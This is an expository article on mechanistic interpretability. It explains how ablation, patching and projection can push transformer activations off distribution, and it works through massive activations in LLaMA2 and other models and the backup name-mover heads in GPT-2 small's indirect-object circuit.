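# Faithful explanations when ablation pushes a neural network off distribution

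## What ablation, patching and projection do, and what a faithful circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a neural network does by describing the computations inside it. An explanation identifies some internal parts and describes what each one does. For example, one group of units might detect a repeated word, and another might copy a name to the output. Researchers test such explanations by intervening. They run the network on an input, overwrite an internal value partway through, let the rest of the computation continue, and compare the result with what the explanation predicts.

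Overwriting a value can leave the network in a state that no ordinary input produces, which researchers call off distribution or out of distribution. Training fitted the later layers to states that ordinary inputs produce, so they may not respond sensibly to this one. They may compensate for the damage, break down, or produce the expected answer through an unusual computation. An experiment meant to show how the intact network works may therefore partly measure its response to damage.

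### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the experiments concern transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and scores every possible next token. At each token position it carries a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the step at layer l as

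zₗ = zₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where z is the residual stream, a the output of the attention layer and m the output of the MLP layer. An attention layer contains several heads working side by side. Each head takes a weighted mixture of information from the current and earlier positions and adds it to the stream at the current one; no other part moves information between positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network of neurons that transforms the vector at one position on its own. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this literature rests, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

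At the end, the model normalizes the residual stream, in the simplest version by dividing the vector by its root-mean-square size. A final matrix turns the result into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which are then converted into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each part's contribution to a logit is a separate term, which a researcher can read off directly as long as the divisor stays fixed. Interventions usually change the divisor. For example, removing a large contribution shrinks it, which magnifies everything that remains.

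The usual measure of behavior is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off just before naming the person John gives a drink to. The right answer is Mary, so the logit difference is Mary's logit minus John's. Across the sentences, the difference averaged 3.56. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this measure to most others because it is nearly linear in the residual stream and because the effect of a part that raises both names equally cancels out. They also warn of a false positive. When the model starts out favoring the wrong answer, an intervention that just breaks the model and flattens all its predictions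 lowers the wrong answer's score, which looks like an improvement.

### Interventions as assignments

Here a(x) is the value a component takes on input x, and a ← v means overwriting that value with v. Parts that run before the component or in parallel with it keep their ordinary values, while later parts recompute from the altered stream.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zero (a ← 0). Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later parts of the network may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. For example, a component that writes roughly 5 on every input carries almost no information about the input, yet zeroing it shifts what later components read from the stream by about 5. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zeroing even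 an irrelevant component can push relevant ones off distribution, and reports that circuits had to be larger under zero ablation to keep their performance. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, describes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference distribution of inputs x′, a ← E[a(x′)]. This keeps the constant offset and anything else the reference inputs share. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) stress in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that averaging deletes only the information that varies across those inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the replacement value kept the fact that a name belongs at that point but lost which name it was and the fact that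 one name occurs twice. Different reference sentences would have removed different information, so "we mean-ablated the head" doesn't fully describe an experiment. The average may also be a value the component never takes. For example, a head that writes +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half has a mean of 0.

Resample ablation replaces a with a(x′), where x′ is drawn at random from the reference distribution. (Some authors also use the name for patching from a deliberately chosen input.) Every inserted value is one that the component really produces. The mismatch is instead between the component, which carries information about x′, and its neighbors, which carry information about x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways any replacement can hurt performance. Deletion removes what the component conveyed about the input. Spoofing inserts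 false information, which either makes the model treat x as a different input or conflicts with the remaining information and produces later activations that never arose in training. To measure how much a component contributes, a researcher needs the effect of deletion alone, but a raw drop in performance also includes the effect of spoofing.

Li and Janson's remedy, optimal ablation, sets a ← c, where the constant c minimizes the average gap between the ablated model's predictions and the intact model's. A constant gives later layers no information about the input, so the deletion is total. Li and Janson prove that no other input-independent replacement gives a smaller average loss. This keeps the harm from spoofing as low as a total deletion permits, though not necessarily at zero, because every available value may convey something. The guarantee covers only performance, and c may fall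 outside the component's ordinary range.

Adding noise means setting a ← a(x) + ε, where ε is a random vector, usually Gaussian. Some of the original information remains, and how much depends on the size of the noise. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in one well-known setup, where researchers add noise to the token embeddings, the model can still recover the right completion if the noise is slightly reduced. Too much noise can take the model far off distribution, a risk that Miller and colleagues also attribute to zero ablation.

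Activation patching uses a chosen pair of prompts instead of a random draw. Take "The Colosseum is in" as the clean prompt and "The Louvre is in" as the corrupted one. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt and sets a ← a(corrupted); denoising runs it on the corrupted prompt and sets a ← a(clean). Because the prompts share a language, a sentence structure and a question about location, the patch changes only what depends on the landmark. Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests what is necessary to maintain a behavior and denoising tests what is sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If a behavior requires two components together, noising either one breaks it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If either component is enough, denoising one restores the behavior, but noising only one doesn't break it. Heimersheim and Nanda expect patching to take a model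 less far off distribution than ablation does. But in the noised run, one component responds to the Louvre and the rest to the Colosseum, and there may be no single prompt that produces that combination.

Projection acts on a direction instead of a whole component. Let h be an activation vector and u a vector of length 1 that, by hypothesis, carries some concept. The assignment is

h ← (I − uuᵀ)h = h − (u·h)u

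After projection, the coordinate of h along u is 0 for every input, and the coordinates perpendicular to u are unchanged. For several directions, a matrix U of perpendicular unit vectors replaces u. Projection is in effect a zero ablation of one coordinate, so it has the same weakness. If u·h lies between 4 and 6 on all ordinary text, then 0 is outside its usual range. Normalization after projection can also change the other coordinates. If h = (3, 4) and u points along the first axis, projection gives (0, 4), which has length 4 instead of 5. When the model then rescales the vector to a standard length, the second coordinate is a quarter larger than it would have been without projection.

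Subspace patching combines the two ideas. It gives the target vector the source vector's coordinate along u and keeps the rest: h ← h + uuᵀ(h_source − h). The result can be unnatural even when both vectors are natural. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a simple example. Suppose the natural vectors of some class fill a disc of radius r. Take the first coordinate from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both measured from the center. The patched point is (r, r), which is outside the disc at distance r√2 from the center. They show that, for every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, enough patches will produce some points outside the shape. On real models, they tested three popular methods and found that the distance between natural and altered activations exceeded the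 distance among natural activations in each case.

An intervention can push activations off distribution without spoiling an experiment. If the next weight matrix W maps the off-distribution part v to zero, then W(h + v) = Wh, and everything computed from that product is unchanged. Grant and colleagues therefore judge harm by the claim being tested, not by distance from the natural distribution. Their example of a harmful case is a network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. To turn a B input into an A input, they add the average difference between the two classes to its hidden vector, a standard method, and the output flips to A as the hypothesis predicts. For one of the two kinds of B input, however, the flip comes entirely from a unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. The flip disappears when they move the altered vector back among mixtures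 of real A vectors. The inactive unit is a hidden pathway, a computation that ordinary inputs do not use but an intervention can activate. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) calls an intervention that works through such a pathway a wrong-mechanism success.

### Total effect, direct effect and a toy backup

Even with a perfect replacement value, the researcher must still decide whether later parts of the network may respond to it. McGrath and colleagues borrow two quantities from causal inference. The total effect of changing a component is the change in output when everything later recomputes. The direct effect is the change in output when the researcher holds every other component at its value from the unmodified run, so that the change reaches the output only through the component's own path.

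A two-part network is enough to pull the two apart. A primary component writes a = 2. A backup reads a and writes 0.8·max(0, 2 − a), which is nothing at all as long as the primary does its normal work. The output is the sum of the two. (The Hydra paper has a similar toy in which the backup restores the output completely; here it restores 80%.)

| Run | Primary | Backup | Output | Drop from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
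| Intact | 2 | 0 | 2 | none |
| Primary set to 0, backup free to respond | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 (total effect) |
| Primary set to 0, backup frozen at its clean value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (direct effect) |
| Primary set to a mean of 1, backup free to respond | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 (total effect) |

On ordinary inputs, the primary accounts for all of the behavior, but someone who saw only the second row would conclude that it accounts for a fifth. Mean ablation makes the primary look even less important, because the replacement leaves half of the signal in place and the backup then supplies most of the missing half.

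Freezing the backup gives the right answer here, but it still puts the network in an off-distribution state. An unfrozen backup writes 1.6 whenever the primary writes 0, so the network could never reach a state with both at 0 on its own. The freeze does no harm in the toy because the last step is plain addition. In a transformer the last step includes normalization, so McGrath and colleagues have to fix the divisor at its clean value before the contributions add up in the same way.

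### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that supposedly produces a given behavior. To score one, researchers run the full network while ablating everything outside the circuit. Let m(C) be the average score of that run, typically a logit difference, m(M) the score of the intact model, and m(∅) the score with every component ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, define

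faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model on this measure, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with everything ablated. Other papers use "faithfulness" for related quantities. Wang and colleagues use the difference between the average scores of the full model and the circuit, which was 0.46 for their circuit, compared with a full-model score of 3.56. The often-repeated figure of 87% for this circuit comes from dividing m(C) by m(M) without subtracting a baseline, so it agrees with the ratio above only when m(∅) is zero. If m(M) = 4, m(C) = 3 and m(∅) = 1, dividing m(C) by m(M) gives 75%, while the ratio above gives 67%.

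In the toy network under zero ablation, m(∅) is 0 and the primary alone has a faithfulness of 2/2 = 1, making it a perfect circuit. The backup writes nothing on any ordinary input, but with the primary set to zero, it has a fairly high faithfulness of 1.6/2 = 0.8.

Mean ablation can produce an odder result, a faithfulness score well above 1. Suppose that the primary averages 1 over the reference inputs and never exceeds 2, so that the backup averages 0.8. With both at their means, the output is 1.8. The primary alone, with the backup at its mean, gives 2.8, so its faithfulness is (2.8 − 1.8)/(2 − 1.8) = 5. This score is useless as a grade because the fully ablated network performs nearly as well as the intact one, which leaves a denominator of only 0.2.

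A circuit is complete if it leaves nothing out. In Wang and colleagues' version of the test, removing any subset K of the circuit C from both C and the full model M should leave them with similar scores, so |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| should be small for every K. Arora and colleagues instead ablate the whole circuit, keep everything else, and compute the same ratio as for faithfulness, so a complete circuit scores 0. This amounts to checking only K = C and dividing by the normal range. It takes much less computation than checking every subset, which is infeasible because the number of subsets grows exponentially. It is also a weaker test, because it covers only one subset. The toy circuit that contains only the primary fails both versions. Removing the primary leaves the circuit empty with an output of 0, while the full network still outputs 1.6, so the gap is 1.6 and the normalized score is 0.8.

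Minimality means that the circuit contains no unnecessary components. A component v passes if there is some subset K of the rest of the circuit for which removing v as well as K makes a large difference, so that |m(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − m(C∖K)| is large. In a toy circuit that contains both a primary component and its backup, removing the backup alone changes nothing, but removing it after the primary takes the output from 1.6 to 0. The backup therefore passes with K = {primary}.

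Completeness and minimality together therefore put the backup in the circuit, as they did with the backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. This is a reasonable convention for someone who wants to know everything that could produce the behavior, but it means that a complete circuit can include parts the intact network doesn't use.

### Four claims that need different evidence

Papers move easily between four statements about a component or circuit, often within one paragraph.

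The first is that the intact network relies on this part on ordinary inputs. In the toy, the primary's clean value of 2 and direct effect of 2 are evidence that the network uses it, while the backup's clean value of 0 rules the backup out. The total effect of 0.4 is weak evidence either way, because it shows only that something changed, and its small size does not count against use. A researcher who hypothesized that the primary hardly matters, and predicted that the output would stay near 2 without it, would see 1.6 and take the hypothesis as confirmed, which would be a small example of a wrong-mechanism success. For parts deeper in a real network, which act mostly through other parts, the direct effect is not enough, and the researcher also has to trace intermediate steps.

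A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behavior when the rest of the network takes stated replacement values. Faithfulness scores support only this conditional claim. Under zero ablation, the primary's score of 1 and the backup's 0.8 both correctly measure sufficiency, even though only one of the two components contributes to the behavior in the intact network. Miller and colleagues also distinguish two experiments that often share a name. One runs a clean input and ablates everything outside the circuit. The other runs a corrupted input and restores clean values inside the circuit. In the second experiment, the clean signal can also leave the circuit and travel through outside connections, so a good score is weaker evidence about the circuit on its own.

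A part is needed if the behavior fails without it. The total effect is the right measure of this, and 1.6 out of 2 means that the toy network mostly does not need its primary. It can still rely on the primary entirely, much as a building with a generator can draw all its power from the grid every day without needing it. The zero output with the backup frozen does not show need, because the researcher has disabled the backup. The 1.8 from mean ablation does not show need either, because that run weakened the primary without removing it.

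The last claim is about the damaged network itself, whose output is 1.6 with the primary at 0 and 1.8 with the primary at 1. Every intervention establishes a claim of this kind, however far off distribution it pushes the network, because the claim covers only what the altered network did. Sometimes that is what a researcher wants to know, for instance before deleting the component to make a model smaller. A claim about use also requires evidence that the intervention did not activate a computation that the intact network leaves idle, and the toy's total effect cannot provide that evidence.

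## Massive activations: zeroing a few values breaks the model, setting them to their mean does not

A massive activation is a single number in the residual stream that is often thousands of times larger than a typical one and stays almost the same whatever text the model reads. It is an extreme case of a constant offset that later layers rely on and that zero ablation removes. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* and loosely defined them as having a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

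The main example was LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 language model from Meta with 4,096 coordinates at each token position. A short sentence gives about 40,000 values at one layer, of which at most four were massive. The largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. The massive values always appeared in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Across 100 longer texts, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the average. A value of median size averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, which is larger than the average itself.

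Models acquire these values during training. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) found none at the start of training in Pythia, a family of nine models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Which coordinates hold the values seems to be arbitrary. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three training runs of one Pythia model that differed only in their random seed, and found that no two runs shared any of their three largest coordinates.

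### The 2024 experiment

Sun and colleagues edited LLaMA2-7B at the output of layer 2, where the massive activations first appear, and let the remaining 30 layers run normally. They set the massive activations either to zero or to their averages over 100 texts. They did the same at layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B. They then measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among (lower is better), and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

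| Edit | 7B perplexity | 7B accuracy | 13B perplexity | 13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these benchmarks, so the zeroed models had lost every ability the tests measure. The models with averages inserted performed as well as before, even though the averages came from a separate collection of texts and contained no information about the test questions.

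As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of values of about median size, and performance did not drop, so zeroing just any four values doesn't break the model. But this control doesn't separate the role of these coordinates from the size of the change, because zeroing an ordinary value moves it by about 0.2, while zeroing the largest one moves it by about 2,500.

A control of matching size may not exist. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied two models that alternate ordinary attention layers with layers that have a fixed-size memory. They looked for four other coordinates whose removal would move the vector by nearly the same distance, and found none in 4,096 cases per model. The largest alternatives typically reached 7% of the required distance in one model and 17% in the other. Replacing the values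 with their mean is therefore the more informative comparison, because it overwrites the same coordinates but leaves them near their usual size.

### Normalization at the first token

LLaMA2 applies root-mean-square normalization before every attention and MLP layer, not only at the end. Take a vector with 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the others equal to 1. Its root mean square is

√[(1,000² + 4,095 × 1²) / 4,096] ≈ 15.7

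After division, the large coordinate is about 63.9 and each of the others is about 0.064. Setting the large coordinate to zero lowers the root mean square to almost exactly 1, so each of the others is about 1 after division. That is about 16 times larger than before, although the edit did not touch them. The edit also turns the vector by about 86 degrees. Changing the large coordinate from 1,000 to 1,050, a deviation of the size that occurs naturally in LLaMA2-7B, turns it by less than a fifth of a degree.

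The activations in LLaMA2-7B are more lopsided than those in the example. The two largest values alone make the divisor at the first token at least 46. But how much the divisor changes when the largest value is removed depends on how far that value exceeds the others. When McClendon and colleagues removed the largest value in a model with 51 million parameters, the root mean square changed by only about 5%, because several other coordinates were nearly as large.

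Rescaling accounts for only part of the damage from zeroing these values. Su and colleagues zeroed the four largest first-token values before every full attention layer, then repeated the edit with the divisor frozen at its value before the deletion. In the smaller model, average accuracy on four retrieval tasks was 28.9% when intact, 4.5% after ordinary zeroing and 15.2% with the divisor frozen. In the larger model, the figures were 47.1%, 28.9% and 22.3%, so freezing the divisor lowered accuracy further.

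### Attention to the first token

Normalization works on one position at a time, so the rescaling directly affects only the first token and any other position with massive activations. The damage spreads to the other positions through attention. A head's attention weights are positive and add up to 1, so some tokens receive weight even when none is relevant. In LLaMA2-7B, from layer 3 onward, most of the attention weight goes to the tokens with massive activations. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks.

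Sun and colleagues traced the steps in the intact model. After normalization, the vector at a sink token consists almost entirely of two coordinates. The head computes a key and a value from this vector. The key determines how strongly later tokens attend to the sink, and the value is what they receive from it. The attention scores for sink tokens are slightly positive while most others are negative, so the sinks get most of the attention weight. Their contribution is nearly identical for every later token and very similar across texts, so the head in effect adds a constant.

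If the massive activations are set to zero, the sink token should lose its distinctive key. Attention weight would then move to other tokens, and heads that normally add a constant would copy information from those tokens instead. This last step is an inference from the intact model, because the experiment measured perplexity and accuracy after zeroing, not attention.

Sun and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations, which gives some support to the idea that massive activations supply a constant. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) reproduced the disappearance in GPT-2, but not in a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, where the largest activation was 1,512 with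 the extra key and value and 1,416 without them.

Owen and colleagues also trained a model with a squashing function in place of normalization. Its massive activations disappeared, but attention still concentrated on particular tokens, though less strongly. They say this challenges the idea that normalization produces these attention sinks. The result shows that sinks can form without normalization, but a model trained with normalization may still depend on it to form them.

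### Whether the disturbance grows in later layers

A layer adds its output to the stream, so a disturbance δ in its input leaves as δ plus the resulting change in that output. The disturbance grows if that change points the same way as δ and shrinks if it points the opposite way. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, remarks that each layer contains both kinds of influence. Normalization shrinks a disturbance of fixed size more strongly when the surrounding vector is large, while the weight matrices that follow can stretch it. These factors multiply across layers, so thirty layers that each enlarge a disturbance by 10% make it about 17 times larger, and thirty that each shrink it by 10% leave about 4% of it.

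*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) leaves open which of these is typical of trained networks. It derives a limit on how much one attention layer can amplify a disturbance, and the limit held at all twelve sites tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The paper does not chain the limit across many layers, and even a chained limit would only cap how large a disturbance could become.

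Zeroing a massive activation also removes some protection against further disturbances. In the worked example, normalization divides a small disturbance in the ordinary coordinates by 15.7 while the large value is present and by about 1 after it is zeroed.

The experiments don't establish that LLaMA2-7B collapses because a small error grows at every layer. Sun and colleagues and Owen and colleagues measured performance at the output. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar collapse after masking a few critical neurons, but it gives the change in normalization averaged over all layers, and an average can't distinguish growth from a steady shift.

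Zeroing these values could also break the model completely without any error growing from one layer to the next. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations appear at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to one layer, after which the vector at the affected token keeps a highly consistent pattern. If no later layer writes the values again, one edit removes a constant that nearly every subsequent layer would have received.

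### Which models break

Owen and colleagues repeated the zeroing experiment on a wider range of models. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, with the usual start-of-text marker included.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B-0724 | 7.14 | 15,550 |
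| LLaMA2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 102 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 9.79 | 10.21 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-2 | 64.40 | 64.30 |

One further model, OLMo-2-7B, had no massive activations to remove. Setting the values to their means left perplexity on this text almost unchanged in every model in the table.

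LLaMA2-7B's perplexity is finite here, so the infinity in the earlier study may reflect a difference in numerical handling. Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B did much worse, with perplexities in the millions or beyond. Guessing evenly among all tokens would give a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which is about 256,000 for Gemma-7B and 33,000 for Mistral-7B, so both models must have confidently predicted wrong tokens. In Li and Janson's terms, zeroing caused spoofing as well as deletion.

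Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would break. Size does not predict it, since Gemma-3-4B was badly damaged while the 1B and 12B versions hardly changed. They noticed a weak tendency for the damage to be greater in models where the massive activations jump up in the first few layers, stay flat and then drop sharply at the end, as in LLaMA2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B, which did not break, they rise in several steps. Perhaps later layers partly rebuild the massive activations, although Owen and colleagues say the edit eliminates them.

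The best evidence from training that massive activations act as a constant comes from GPT-2, where adding the extra key and value made them unnecessary. But the ordinary GPT-2 also works almost perfectly when they are zeroed, which complicates this evidence.

The hybrid models fell between these extremes. Su and colleagues tested six, with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and all of them lost accuracy when the four largest first-token values were zeroed before each full attention layer. Average accuracy across ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 66.8% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, but from 36.9% to 4.3% on the hardest test of finding a fact hidden in a long text. In two of the models, they tried zeroing four random coordinates instead, and performance stayed close to normal.

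### A needed constant is not information about the input

LLaMA2-7B depends on its massive activations being near their usual values, but not on their varying with the text, at least for anything these benchmarks measure. Both experiments are necessary to show this. The zeroing result alone might lead someone to conclude that the four values hold information essential to answering the questions, while the mean replacement alone might suggest that they do nothing.

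This comparison works only if the replacement preserves the constant. Su and colleagues also tried a mean replacement, which reduced average retrieval accuracy from 28.9% to 21.9% in the smaller hybrid model and from 47.1% to 21.9% in the larger. But they averaged each coordinate over all the tokens in the prompt, while Sun and colleagues averaged only the massive activations, over many texts. If a coordinate is 1,000 at the first of 500 tokens and 0 at the rest, its average over the prompt is 2. Inserting a 2 at the first token is nearly the same as zeroing it, so the drop in accuracy isn't evidence that variation between texts matters.

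## Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small: backup heads take over after removal

Setting LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to their mean did no harm because later layers needed only a constant from them. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated the three attention heads that write the answer in the Mary-and-John task, and the model's score fell by only 5%. These heads carry information about the input, so the small drop has a different explanation. Other heads, which contribute much less in the intact model, took over.

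That task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues built its unfinished sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. A typical one is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the model's 144 heads appear to carry out this procedure.

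### The circuit, group by group

In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero. The positions refer to the example sentence.

| Group | Heads | Where they attend | What they write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second John to the first | That the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | From "went" to the first John | That the preceding word was John |
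| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second John to "went" | The same information as the duplicate-token heads, by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From the final "to" to the second John | A signal that steers the name movers away from John |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From the final "to" to Mary | A higher score for Mary |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From the final "to" to Mary | A lower score for Mary |
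| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | From the final "to" to one or both names | Much more after the name movers are gone |

Wang and colleagues used a method they call path patching to work backward from the output, starting with the heads that act on the logits, then finding the heads that act on those, and so on. To test whether one head acts directly on another, they gave the receiving head the signal that the sender would produce on a sentence with three unrelated names. They froze all other heads at their original values so the change could not travel through them. A large drop in the logit difference meant the direct path mattered.

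Wang and colleagues also tested what each group of heads does. On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on Mary. When names were passed through these heads' weights alone, the same name came out among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Reversing only the information about where John first appeared took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favored John. Reversing only the information about which name was repeated took it to 1.77, and reversing both took it to −3.16.

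Wang and colleagues scored the circuit by mean ablation. They averaged activations over the three-name sentences separately for each template, because a position that holds a verb in one template may hold a name in another. The circuit's 87% score depends on the MLPs, which they left intact throughout. Ablating all the MLPs after the first layer lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

### How removing a whole group revealed the backups

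Most groups contain several heads that do nearly the same thing, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check that they had not missed any. After the 5% drop in performance, they repeated path patching on the damaged model. Several heads that had contributed slightly before now contributed the most. The negative name movers also lowered Mary's score less, and one of them, head 10.7, now raised it.

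Wang and colleagues counted eight heads as backups because they belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2% after the removal. They call this threshold arbitrary, so the list is partly a matter of convention. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two attend mainly to John.

Judged by faithfulness alone, there is no reason to include the backup heads. A smaller circuit without the backups or the negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's score, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. The effects of leaving out both kinds of head may partly cancel, since backups raise the score and negative heads lower it. The 26-head circuit does better on completeness when the test removes random sets of heads or whole groups. But a worst-case search found sets whose removal left the 26-head circuit and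 the full model as much as 3.09 apart, so the circuit leaves out something important even with the backups. The smaller circuit did about equally badly on that search.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) partly explain why the backups copy less while the name movers are intact. They multiplied the weights that produce the name movers' output by the weights that set later heads' attention. When the name movers copy a name, the backups attend less to that name and the negative heads attend more to it. Removing the name movers reverses both effects, so the backups copy Mary more and the negative heads suppress it less. The two negative heads account for 39% of the recovery. It is less clear which signal from the name movers affects the backups. Removing the direction that raises Mary's logit from the name movers' output changed most backups very little, so the signal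 must lie mostly in other directions.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn the search for backups into a score. The researcher supplies a primary set S, here the three name movers. For every other head u, the method measures the effect of ablating u in the intact model and again in a model that has already lost S. Let z(A) be the vector of logits when the heads in A are ablated. The two effects are

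δ(u) = z(∅) − z({u})

δ(u | S) = z(S) − z(S ∪ {u})

and the score is the growth in size from one to the other:

score(u) = size[δ(u | S)] − size[δ(u)]

The size of a vector of logit changes v is its variance under the intact model's token probabilities, Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², averaged over prompts. Here pᵢ is the probability of token i and v̄ = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ is the mean change. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect this measure, and tokens with higher probability count more. It can be computed without specifying the right answer.

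The score picks up interactions between parts, as the toy network with a primary and a backup shows. Removing the primary raises the backup's ablation effect from 0 to 1.6, and this increase equals the interaction between the two. Removing both has an effect of 2, removing the primary alone has an effect of 0.4 and removing the backup alone has an effect of 0, which leaves 2 − 0.4 − 0 = 1.6 that the separate removals do not explain. Gong and colleagues prove that, in general, δ(u | S) − δ(u) equals the sum of the interactions between u and every non-empty subset of S. The method gets this total from two ablation runs per head, without measuring each interaction.

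They also prove that the usual measurements on an intact model can fail to tell a backup from an irrelevant head. Suppose the output is

q + (1 − q)·b

where q is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is the backup's activation, equal to 1. A second head, n, also has an activation of 1, but nothing reads it. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating the backup has no effect, and the derivative of the output with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. All of this is equally true of n, so any score that uses only a head's own activation, derivative and ablation effect must rate the two heads the same. Once q is 0, the output equals b. Ablating the backup now takes it from 1 to 0, and ablating n still does nothing.

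### What the method found in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues used one sentence template and zero ablation. The intact model's logit difference averaged 2.57, and removing the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. The table breaks down this change by each group of heads' direct contribution to the logit difference.

| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
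| Eight backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution rose by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.16, so the documented backups supply only about half of the recovery. This fits the finding of McDougall and colleagues, since the other heads include the negative name movers. The backups also contribute in the intact model. Removing all eight from it reduced performance by 0.30, slightly more than removing the three name movers did, so the two groups would seem about equally important if judged by total effects alone. Removing all eleven heads reduced performance by 1.30, nearly twice the sum of their individual effects (0.67).

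Gong and colleagues then ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked how high the eight documented backups ranked. They report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
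| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |
| Growth, with normalization frozen | 0.983 |
| Growth after removing matched wrong heads | about 0.40 |

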